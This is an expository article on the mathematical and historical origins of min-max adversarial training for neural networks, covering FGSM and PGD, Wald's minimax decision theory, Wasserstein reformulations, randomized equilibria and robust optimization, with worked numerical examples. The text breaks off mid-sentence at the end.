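# Robust optimization and the origins of min-max adversarial training in deep learning

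## The min-max training problem and three accounts of its origin

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. At each step of training, an algorithm searches for the change to each example that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed examples. Researchers developed the version for deep neural networks between 2013 and 2017, mostly on image recognition. It is still the most widely used strategy for robustness, according to Gonçalves et al. (2026) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. The mathematical problem behind it, a minimization with a maximization inside, is much older than deep learning, but whether the method is also older is disputed.

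### Average loss and worst-case loss

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input: "cat" or "dog" to a photograph, "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. In a neural network this function depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, for which the usual symbol is $\theta$. Training means choosing them, and for that one needs a measure of how wrong the model is on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is such a measure. It is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large otherwise. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss,

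$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that examples come from and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it. Nobody has access to $D$ itself, so in practice the average runs over a finite training set. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little the other way.

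A model can have a low average loss and still perform terribly on inputs very close to its training examples. In their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a computed pattern multiplied by 0.005, the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig. An adversarial example is an input, like this one, that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong.

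Training against such inputs requires specifying the perturbation set $S$, the set of changes the attacker may make. It is nearly always a norm ball. A norm measures the size of a change, and the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every change of size at most $\varepsilon$. With ordinary straight-line length (the $\ell_2$ norm), the ball is round. The most common choice for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single coordinate. Its ball is a box, so every pixel may increase or decrease by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. People choose norm balls largely for convenience. Mądry and Kolter list rotations and translations as other candidates, call the choice an important question, and set it aside.

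Once $S$ is fixed, the training problem takes the form in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it famous:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's job. The outer minimization chooses the parameters that make this worst-case loss, averaged over examples, as small as possible. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses that, because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and can tailor the attack to the finished model. If the worst-case loss at an example is close to zero, no change in $S$ can fool the model there, even one produced by an attack that nobody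 has thought of yet. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $S$.

Whether the min-max problem can be solved depends on the shape of the loss. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill leads to the lowest point, and a concave function is shaped like a dome, so moving uphill leads to the highest. Min-max problems are comparatively well behaved when the loss is convex in the variables being minimized over and concave in those being maximized over. A deep network's loss is nonconvex in the parameters and nonconcave in the input, so both the minimization and the maximization can have many local optima, and a search that reaches one cannot tell from there whether a better one exists. Linear models are far easier. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) treats adversarial training of these models as a convex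 problem and achieves much faster convergence than the methods for deep networks allow.

### Searching for the worst change

For networks, then, the inner maximization has no formula for its answer, and one has to search. The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes a single step:

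$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input, not the parameters, and shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and each pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and his coauthors derived the rule by treating the loss as linear around $x$. Where the loss is linear, the rule gives the best attack in the box.

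Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_{x+S}$ denotes projection. If a step leaves the allowed region around $x$, the algorithm returns to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means clipping each coordinate. The attack increases the loss, but the method is called "descent" because of the convention of minimizing the negative of the loss. Unlike a single step, a sequence of steps can change direction as the gradient of the loss changes. In practice, PGD often starts from a random point in the box. FGSM is the special case of one step from $x$ itself with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. The literature does not always keep the two names separate. *An Analytical and Geometric Perspective on Adversarial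 Robustness* (García Trillos and Jacobs, 2023), for example, uses the name PGD for the one-step formula.

Adversarial training puts one of these attacks inside the ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, hold the parameters fixed and run the attack to find a change $\delta$ that approximately maximizes the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the changed inputs $x+\delta$, and average it over the batch.
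4. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient.
5. Go back to step 1 with a new batch, so that the next attack targets the updated model.

The gradient computation in step 3 treats the worst $\delta$ as a constant, even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the derivatives of a maximum, permits this under smoothness conditions if $\delta$ is the exact maximizer, but PGD on a network may find only a good approximation.

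*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all of the method's computation beyond ordinary training to the search in step 2, since every PGD step needs its own gradient. Goodfellow and his coauthors tested random noise as a substitute on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Without any defense, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on images in which every pixel had moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%. Noise does little because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, and it almost never produces the damaging combinations, in which the effects all add up in the same direction.

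*From adversarial examples to training robust models* runs the full loop with PGD, also on MNIST but with a smaller box ($\varepsilon = 0.1$ on pixel values between 0 and 1, and 20 steps of 0.01). After ordinary training, a small network misclassified about 1% of the test images, and about 71% once PGD had altered them. After adversarial training, the error under the same attack was 2.8%. According to the chapter, doing well against the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness, so it also reports PGD runs with more steps and with random starting points, where the error stayed below 3%.

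### A worked example

A two-dimensional example illustrates all of this. A linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1)$ computes the score $w\cdot x = 2x_1 - x_2$ and predicts $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The input $x = (1, 0.5)$ has the correct label $y = +1$ and a score of $1.5$. The logistic loss, a standard choice for two-class problems, is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, or about 0.201 for this input.

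An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.2 can move the input anywhere in a square, with the first coordinate between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is linear, so it is lowest at a corner of the square, and the loss is highest there because it falls as the score rises. Computing the loss at all four corners therefore solves the inner maximization exactly.

| Corner | Score | Logistic loss |
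|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 1.3 | 0.241 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.341 |
| (1.2, 0.3) | 2.1 | 0.116 |
| (1.2, 0.7) | 1.7 | 0.168 |

The worst corner is (0.8, 0.7), where the score drops from 1.5 to 0.9 and the loss rises from about 0.201 to 0.341. The classifier still labels this point correctly, so strictly speaking the square contains no adversarial example. The score would fall below zero only if the attacker could change each coordinate by more than 0.5.

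FGSM finds this corner without checking the others. The gradient of the loss at $x$ is about $(-0.365, 0.182)$, so the signs are minus and plus, and a step of 0.2 in each coordinate lands on (0.8, 0.7). One step is enough because the score is linear in the input, so the direction that lowers it is the same at every point of the square. PGD from $x$ with steps of 0.05 reaches the same corner after four steps. A fifth step would leave the square, and the projection would return the point to the corner.

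The general rule is that the worst change in a box lowers the score of a correctly labeled example by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.2 \times (2 + 1) = 0.6$. The symbol for that sum is $\|w\|_1$. As Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, write it for the whole class of such models, the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ln\big(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\big) = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

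The maximization has disappeared, leaving an ordinary convex minimization over the weights. One outer step at the corner (0.8, 0.7), with a step size of 1, completes the loop. It moves the weights to about $(2.23, -0.80)$ and lowers the worst-case loss on this example from 0.341 to 0.257.

The same arithmetic explains how invisible changes to an image can have a large effect. If an input has $n$ coordinates and the weights have average size $m$, then, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, although no coordinate moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The shift grows with $n$, so it is much larger for a 784-pixel MNIST image than for an input with two coordinates. On MNIST, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% got 99% wrong after an FGSM step of 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point inside the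 box, so the corner that FGSM picks may not be the worst one, which is why it helps to take many steps.

### Three accounts of the history

According to the continuity account, adversarial training is robust optimization applied to neural networks. Robust optimization is the branch of optimization that seeks solutions that work for every value of the data in a given set. Mądry and colleagues take this view, saying that their formula has a long history in the field, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* calls the training loop a basic technique of robust optimization.

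According to the forgotten-predecessors account, computer security researchers had been attacking and hardening classifiers since 2004, and deep learning researchers later made many of the same discoveries independently. Biggio and Roli (2017) made this complaint in *Wild Patterns*, and Biggio (2025) repeated it in a keynote of the same title, under the heading "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!"

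According to the novelty account, the method for solving the min-max problem for deep networks is new, even if the formula is old, because nobody had good reason to expect gradient steps to work on a problem that is nonconvex for the minimizing player and nonconcave for the maximizing player. Mądry and colleagues also hold this view, listing the practical solution of the problem among their key contributions. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) goes further and dates all research on adversarial attack and defense from a 2014 paper on deep networks.

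Mądry and colleagues can hold two of these views without contradiction, since an old formula can have a new use. Biggio also partly agrees with them. The keynote treats "robust optimization" and "adversarial training" as two names for one thing, and credits the 2017 work with the first adversarial training that held up against many kinds of attack. The disagreements concern four narrower questions.

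If min-max adversarial training came from robust optimization, rather than only sharing its mathematics, the papers from 2013 to 2017 should cite robust optimization and use it in their derivations. If researchers started from puzzles about neural networks and encountered the older theory later, then adversarial training resembles robust optimization but did not descend from it.

Biggio and Roli say that gradient search for worst cases was already known, and they count iterative attacks with projected gradients among the rediscoveries. Even if they are right about the attack, using it to train a deep network could still have been new.

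Robust optimization theory justifies adversarial training in the worked example because the inner problem has an exact answer and the outer one is convex. Deep networks lack both properties, and if none of the theory's guarantees hold for them, the theory and the method may share little more than a formula.

The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is a good candidate for an older result that had to be found again. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it for logistic regression in 2014, but Biggio and Roli point to work from 2009 in which Xu and colleagues had already turned worst-case training of another linear classifier, the support vector machine, into ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights.

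## The case for continuity from Wald's decision theory

Mądry and colleagues trace their 2017 formula back to statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald founded in 1939. In Wald's theory, the best procedure is the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Adversarial training also minimizes a worst case, but it finds the maximum loss for each training example and then averages these, whereas Wald averages first and then takes the maximum.

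### Wald's decision problem

In the 1930s, statisticians had separate theories for estimating unknown quantities and for testing hypotheses. Wald was the first to treat both formally as a single problem of deciding under uncertainty, according to *Abraham Wald* (International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008).

The problem starts from a state of nature $F$, the unknown probability distribution that generates the data. The statistician knows only that $F$ belongs to some set $\Omega$. Before seeing any data, the statistician chooses a decision function $d$, a rule that fixes what to decide for every possible observation $X$. A loss $W(F, a)$ measures the cost of decision $a$ when the true state is $F$. The risk of a rule is its expected loss,

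$$R(F, d) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim F}\,[\,W(F, d(X))\,].$$

Since the risk depends on the unknown state, it rarely ranks two rules outright: one may do better in some states and worse in others. A statistician willing to put probabilities on the states, called a prior distribution, can average the risk over them. The rule with the smallest average is the Bayes rule for that prior. Wald doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct such a prior, and preferred to judge each rule by its highest risk. The minimax rule solves

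$$\min_d \; \max_{F\in\Omega} \; R(F, d).$$

Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, put this criterion into the title.

The problem can also be read as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The statistician picks a rule, an imaginary opponent called nature picks a state, and the statistician incurs the risk. Both players may randomize. Lyapunov's *Statistical game* explains that a random choice by nature is a prior, and a random choice by the statistician is a randomized decision rule. The least favourable distribution is the prior that leaves the statistician worst off even when they respond with its Bayes rule. Wald proved that the order in which the players commit does not matter for a broad class of these games. The minimax rule is then the Bayes rule for the least favourable distribution, and the two form a saddle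 point, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This helps in practice because the least favourable distribution is often easier to find than the minimax rule.

The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences reports a difference of opinion about how much Wald's theory owed to the minimax theorem for games that John von Neumann published in 1928. In *Abraham Wald*, Schneeweiss (2005) accepts that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on games influenced the theory's final shape, but finds its main ideas already in Wald's 1939 paper. Wald's later work made the theory much more general. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) dropped the assumption that the loss is continuous, partly to allow losses that are 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, which is also the loss that counts a classifier's mistakes. He published a book with the same title in 1950.

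### Four trials and an unknown proportion

Suppose a statistician sees $X$ successes in four trials of a process that succeeds with unknown probability $p$, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate of $p$. The obvious estimate is $X/4$. It is right on average, so its risk is its variance, $p(1-p)/4$. This is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and largest at $p=1/2$, where it is $1/16$.

*Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) derives the minimax estimate for any number of trials. For four trials, it is $(X+1)/6$, which pulls every estimate towards one half.

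| Successes $X$ | $X/4$ | $(X+1)/6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.833 |

This estimate has a variance of $4p(1-p)/36$ and is off on average by $(1-2p)/6$. Its risk is the variance plus the square of that bias:

$$\frac{4p(1-p)}{36} + \frac{(1-2p)^2}{36} = \frac{4p-4p^2+1-4p+4p^2}{36} = \frac{1}{36}.$$

Every $p$ cancels. Nature can do nothing to raise the statistician's risk above $1/36$, less than half the maximum risk of $X/4$.

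To see that no other rule has a smaller maximum risk, suppose nature draws $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The Bayes rule for this prior is $(X+1)/6$, so every other rule has an average risk of at least $1/36$; for $X/4$, the average is $1/24$. A rule's maximum risk is at least its average risk, so no rule has a maximum below $1/36$. The uniform prior is therefore least favourable, and it forms a saddle point with $(X+1)/6$.

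The minimax estimate protects against the worst case, but it has higher risk than $X/4$ when $p$ is below about 0.13 or above about 0.87. Which estimate is minimax also depends on the loss. Hoff notes that dividing the squared error by $p(1-p)$ makes $X/4$ the minimax estimate.

### Moving the maximum outside the average

Adversarial training fits Wald's scheme if we treat the network as the decision function and the distribution of attacked examples as the state of nature. An attacker who can move each input from the distribution $D$ by at most $\varepsilon$, without changing its label, can produce exactly those distributions $Q$ that lie within $\varepsilon$ of $D$ in the infinity-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$. Each way of transporting the probability in $D$ to form $Q$ has a longest distance that any of it travels, and $W_\infty$ is the smallest of these longest distances.

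The claim is that, for any fixed parameters $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \;=\; \max_{Q:\,W_\infty(D,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,].$$

1. Take any reachable $Q$ and trace each of its inputs $x'$ back to the original $x$. Since $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the loss at $x'$ is no larger than the highest loss in the ball around $x$. Averaging over all examples gives an expected loss under $Q$ no larger than the left side.
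2. Now pick a point of highest loss in the ball around each $x$, and move $x$ there. No input has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, so the result is a reachable distribution $Q^*$, and its expected loss equals the left side exactly. If some ball has no highest point, choose one whose loss is as close to the limit as desired.
3. By step 1 the right side cannot exceed the left, and by step 2 it cannot fall short. Minimizing both over $\theta$ turns the 2017 problem into

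$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\,W_\infty(D,Q)\le\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,],$$

which has Wald's form, with the maximum outside the expectation.

The linear classifier from the worked example, with weights $(2,-1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, illustrates this. Let $D$ put half its probability on the input $(1, 0.5)$ with label $+1$ and half on $(-1, 0)$ with label $-1$. The worst change raises the first loss from 0.201 to 0.341 and the second from 0.127 to 0.220, so the average of the two maxima is 0.281. The distribution with half its probability at $(0.8, 0.7)$ and half at $(-0.8, -0.2)$ has the same expected loss. Randomizing does not help the attacker against a fixed model. For example, sending the first input to $(0.8, 0.7)$ or $(0.8, 0.3)$ with equal probability would lower that input's expected loss from 0.341 to 0.291.

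The equality also requires the worst-case loss to be measurable, so that it has a well-defined average. This can fail for very irregular losses, because the worst-case loss at $x$ is a maximum over infinitely many points. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove the equality for losses that are "upper semi-analytic" in the input, a class that includes every Borel measurable function. In ordinary Euclidean space, Lebesgue measurability is enough. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, meaning that its values near a point never approach anything higher than its value at that point, a single map from old inputs to new ones attains the maximum. A network with continuous activation functions and a continuous loss meets all of these conditions, so they are rarely restrictive in practice.

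*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) had already proved the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues proved an exact reformulation of this kind for bounded, upper semicontinuous losses and wrote that nobody had given one before.

The equality is the best argument for continuity with Wald, because it removes the most obvious difference between the formulas without approximation. Pydi and Jog strengthen the link to statistics by showing that adversarial robustness in two-class problems is equivalent to robust hypothesis testing. Part of their proof uses a theory of minimax tests that Huber and Strassen published in 1973. All these proofs came after 2017, however. They establish that adversarial training poses a problem of Wald's type, but its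 inventors may have reached that problem by another route.

### From a limit on each input to a limit on the average

Wald's set of states represents what the statistician does not know about the world, but the set in adversarial training has a narrower meaning. In practice $D$ is the training set, and the reachable distributions are those an attacker could make from the training examples. If new photographs commonly lie further than $\varepsilon$ from every training photograph, the reachable distributions do not include the one they come from. The formula therefore covers attacks but not the ordinary uncertainty of learning from a sample, which was Wald's starting point.

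Distributionally robust optimization comes closer to Wald on this point. It minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution near the observed one. With the infinity-Wasserstein distance as the measure of nearness, this is adversarial training. The more usual Wasserstein distances limit only the average movement of the inputs, so an attacker can leave most examples alone and move a few a long way. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, and also Staib and Jegelka, applied distributionally robust optimization to training deep networks. Meunier and colleagues object that an average limit does not match the usual attack problem, in which no input may move by more than $\varepsilon$.

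The average limit gives the attacker more power. In the two-point example, an attacker with an average budget of 0.2 can leave the second input unchanged and move both coordinates of the first by 0.4. This lowers the first input's score to 0.3 and raises the average loss from 0.164 to about 0.34, compared with 0.281 under the individual limit. Every distribution that satisfies the individual limit also satisfies the average one, so the worst case under the average limit is at least as bad. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* concludes that adversarial robustness is the less demanding of the two requirements.

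A bound in the other direction also exists. Suppose that a model will face a distribution that differs from the original one by an average movement of at most $\mu$. At most a fraction $\mu/R$ of the examples can then have moved further than $R$, because otherwise the average would exceed $\mu$. All the others stay within the ball of radius $R$, where the adversarial risk already accounts for them. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses this argument to show that

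$$\text{Risk}'(\theta) \le \text{Risk}_A(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{R},$$

where $\text{Risk}'$ is the probability of failure under the new distribution and $\text{Risk}_A$ is the probability of failure when an attacker may move each example by up to $R$. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $R = 0.2$, the shift adds at most five percentage points to the risk. Robustness to attacks therefore does give some protection against a changed world, but the bound is useful only when the average shift is much smaller than the radius.

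Other researchers have used the distributional form in proofs. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses it to study when training on a convenient substitute loss leads to the classifier with the fewest worst-case errors. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) discusses the adversarial problem alongside distributionally robust optimization and minimax work on linear classifiers from before deep learning.

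### A game without a saddle point

The formulas match, but Wald's main results concern a statistician who may use any decision function and may randomize, while adversarial training fits one deterministic network with a fixed architecture.

A small game shows what is lost. Suppose there is one example, two classifiers and two allowed attacks, and each classifier fails under one of the attacks. The entries are losses.

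| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 1 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker sees the choice and uses the attack that defeats it, so the min-max value is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the classifier that withstands the attack, so the max-min value is 0. No pair of choices is stable, because in each of the four cells one player would do better by switching.

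The defender can instead use classifier A with probability $q$ and classifier B otherwise, drawing the classifier after the attacker has chosen. The expected loss is then $q$ under attack 1 and $1-q$ under attack 2. The larger of these is smallest at $q=1/2$, where both are $1/2$. An attacker who commits first to choosing the attack by a fair coin flip can also guarantee an expected loss of $1/2$. When both sides can randomize, the order of moves no longer matters, and the two coin flips form a saddle point.

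In Wald's criterion the statistician moves first and nature second, like the defender and the attacker in the 2017 formula. Wald could prove that, under suitable conditions, the order did not affect the value. No such general result holds for a single deterministic network, and the gap between the two orders can be as wide as it is in this game. Mądry and colleagues use the term "saddle point problem" loosely, since the min-max value they set out to attain is well defined whether or not a saddle point exists.

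After the 1950 book, Wald's last research centred on the role of randomization in decisions, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences. Wald also worked out when a statistician can do without it. Schneeweiss gives the example of estimating a quantity from a convex set under a convex loss. This is why the estimate $(X+1)/6$ needs no randomization.

A similar exception applies to adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues prove that the min-max and max-min values agree for deterministic classifiers when the loss is convex in the parameters, the parameter set is convex, and the attacker can choose among distributions. The linear models in the worked example satisfy the convexity requirement, but deep networks do not.

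### When randomizing helps

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) concluded that the full game has no saddle point in deterministic strategies, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized one does better in the worst case. Pydi and Jog, however, prove that a saddle point does exist without randomization for two-class problems in Euclidean space with a loss that counts mistakes.

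The two results assume different games. In the 2020 paper, the attacker incurs a penalty. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, describe this attacker as leaving an example alone if changing it would not alter the prediction. Pydi and Jog give the attacker the standard limit of $\varepsilon$ and no penalty. They also let the defender choose any measurable decision region, which allows almost any way of dividing the inputs between the two labels.

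An example by Meunier and colleagues shows how much that second freedom matters. Half the data are labeled $-1$ and lie at 0 on a line. The other half are labeled $+1$ and are split evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker can move every input by up to 1. One classifier predicts $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, and another predicts $+1$ only to the right of $1/2$.

Each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the worst-case error to $3/4$. The attacker can still move every $+1$ example to 0, where both classifiers are wrong, but must move each $-1$ example either left or right, which fools only one of them.

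Randomizing helps here only because the defender has just these two classifiers. A third, which predicts $+1$ everywhere, is wrong on exactly half the data whatever the attacker does. No classifier can do better, random or not, since an attacker who moves all the $+1$ examples to 0 makes the two classes impossible to tell apart. The constant classifier and that attack are the kind of deterministic saddle point that Pydi and Jog's theorem promises. (The constant classifier is of course useless for anything else, and without an attack it makes twice as many mistakes as either of the other two.)

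Networks of a fixed design lie between these extremes. They can represent far more than two classifiers, but not every decision region, and practical training minimizes a smoother loss than the count of mistakes. These results do not determine whether a given network family has a deterministic saddle point. Meunier and colleagues show that, for any bounded loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input, the min-max and max-min values are equal if the defender may draw a network at random from the family. An exact saddle point exists if, in addition, the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. Otherwise, the players can come as close to one as they like.

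This extends Wald's theorem to adversarial examples and is a real continuation of the theory, but it has had much less effect on practice. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small color photographs, against attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255. Their algorithm alternates between updating the networks on attacks against the whole mixture and updating the probability of using each network. With one network, the algorithm is ordinary adversarial training.

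The mixtures had slightly over one percentage point more robust accuracy than a single adversarially trained network, and lost no ordinary accuracy. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four networks about twelve times. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each setting and warned that the amount of computation the experiments required made precise conclusions difficult. A gain of one point for four times the computation is weak evidence that the lack of randomization is what limits adversarial training.

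Later work has looked for better algorithms. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that many existing methods for finding randomized equilibria in continuous games assume that players can move without constraints. Those methods do not apply here because the attacker has to stay within the perturbation set.

### Training as a sequence of best responses

In Wald's theory, a statistician can first look for the least favourable distribution and then compute the best rule for it, as in the binomial example. Adversarial training searches only for changes that hurt the current model, not for a distribution that is hard for all classifiers. Pydi and Jog suggest that identifying worst-case distributions could lead to new robust algorithms.

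In the game with two classifiers, attacking the current model can lead to an endless cycle. If the defender starts with classifier A, the attacker answers with attack 1. The defender then switches to B, the attacker switches to attack 2, the defender returns to A, and the cycle repeats. This game has no deterministic saddle point, which may explain the cycle, but Balcan and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen when a saddle point exists.

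They study a linear classifier trained with the loss of a support vector machine. Each feature has an average of opposite sign in the two classes, and the features are independent once the label is known. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker's limit is at least as large as its average, so that an attack can push the average past zero. Take a feature that averages $0.1$ in class $+1$ and $-0.1$ in class $-1$, and an attacker who can change it by $0.3$:

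1. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts $0.3$ in class $+1$ and adds $0.3$ in class $-1$. The averages become $-0.2$ and $0.2$.
2. On these data the feature points the wrong way, so the refitted classifier gives it a weight that is negative or zero.
3. Against a negative weight the attacker does the reverse, and the averages become $0.4$ and $-0.4$. The next classifier cannot give the feature a negative weight, and the cycle can begin again.

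At the saddle point the attacker moves the feature by only $0.1$, less than the limit allows. The feature's average is then zero in both classes, so the best classifier ignores it and the attacker gains nothing by moving it differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every saddle point of this game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. But when non-robust features are numerous enough and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, alternating between the best attack and the best classifier does not converge to that classifier. In their experiment on artificial data, adversarial training produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on unchanged examples and zero robust accuracy.

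The theorem covers training in which the defender refits the model completely after every attack. The usual loop instead takes one small gradient step, which makes the swings smaller, so the proof does not directly apply to networks trained this way. It does show that alternating attacks and updates may not find a saddle point even when one exists.

The problem can be avoided for this linear model because a formula for the worst change removes the maximization, as in the worked example. Balcan and colleagues prove that directly minimizing the resulting loss gives no weight to non-robust features.

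## The case for continuity from robust optimization

The central technique of robust optimization is to replace a worst-case problem with an ordinary one, as this formula does for linear classifiers. The field grew out of planning problems, in which someone must commit to a decision while knowing the data only roughly.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), which papers on robust deep learning later cited, gives the example of a drug company that can extract an active ingredient from either of two raw materials. On the listed figures, the ingredient costs $10,000 per gram from the first material and $9,995 from the second, so the most profitable plan buys only the second, with a calculated profit of $8,820. But the ingredient content of the second material varies by 2%, and that of the first by only 0.5%. If a delivery of the second is 2% weaker than listed, the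 company makes less of the drug and its profit falls by 21%. A plan that allows for the lowest ingredient content of both materials buys only the first and guarantees a profit of about $8,295, 6% less than the calculated profit of the original plan.

### From Soyster's note to a field

The company's problem is a linear program, which means it optimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. In 1973, A. L. Soyster published a note on linear programs whose coefficients can lie anywhere in given intervals. Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two further publications on the subject in the following two decades.

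Several groups took up robust optimization independently around 1997. Kouvelis and Yu worked on problems with whole-number variables, and El Ghaoui and Lebret worked on fitting a linear model to uncertain data by least squares. El Ghaoui and Lebret showed that a worst-case fit can have the same solution as an ordinary fit with a penalty on large coefficients, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022). Ben-Tal and Nemirovski set out a general theory in *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998), and learned of El Ghaoui's work while writing it.

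Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did not claim the worst-case idea as new. They acknowledged that economics, statistics and decision theory already had a vast literature on uncertain objectives, and that engineers in robust control already looked for designs that work for every possible value of the data. Their own work dealt with uncertain constraints, and they also required that a computer be able to solve the resulting problem efficiently.

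This requirement is hard to meet because a constraint that has to hold for every value in a set amounts to infinitely many constraints. The robust counterpart is an equivalent problem with finitely many. When it is also convex and of moderate size, it can be solved by interior-point methods, a family of fast algorithms for convex problems. Ben-Tal and colleagues call finding the cases where this works the main theoretical challenge of the field, because they see no point in reducing a decision to a problem that nobody can solve. For linear programs, the robust counterpart is tractable for essentially any convex uncertainty set that is easy to compute with, but for quadratic constraints, even a box-shaped uncertainty set can make the worst-case problem intractable.

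Ben-Tal and colleagues' list of the field's roots and precursors includes robust control, robust statistics and support vector machines, but not Wald. The founders of modern robust optimization may therefore have taken less from Wald than the shared formula suggests.

### The robust counterpart of one linear constraint

Suppose that a decision $w$ has to satisfy $a\cdot w \ge b$, but the true coefficients are $a+\delta$ for some unknown $\delta$ in an uncertainty set $S$. This is the same object as the perturbation set. The constraint becomes

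$$(a+\delta)\cdot w \ge b \quad \text{for every } \delta\in S.$$

1. Expand the left side to $a\cdot w + \delta\cdot w$. Only the second term depends on $\delta$.
2. The inequality holds for every $\delta$ exactly when it holds for the $\delta$ that makes $\delta\cdot w$ smallest.
3. If $S$ is a box of radius $\varepsilon$, the smallest value is $-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, as in the worked example, because every coordinate can move by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight.
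4. If $S$ is a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the worst $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points directly away from $w$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other choice does more damage. The smallest value is $-\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

The robust counterparts are therefore

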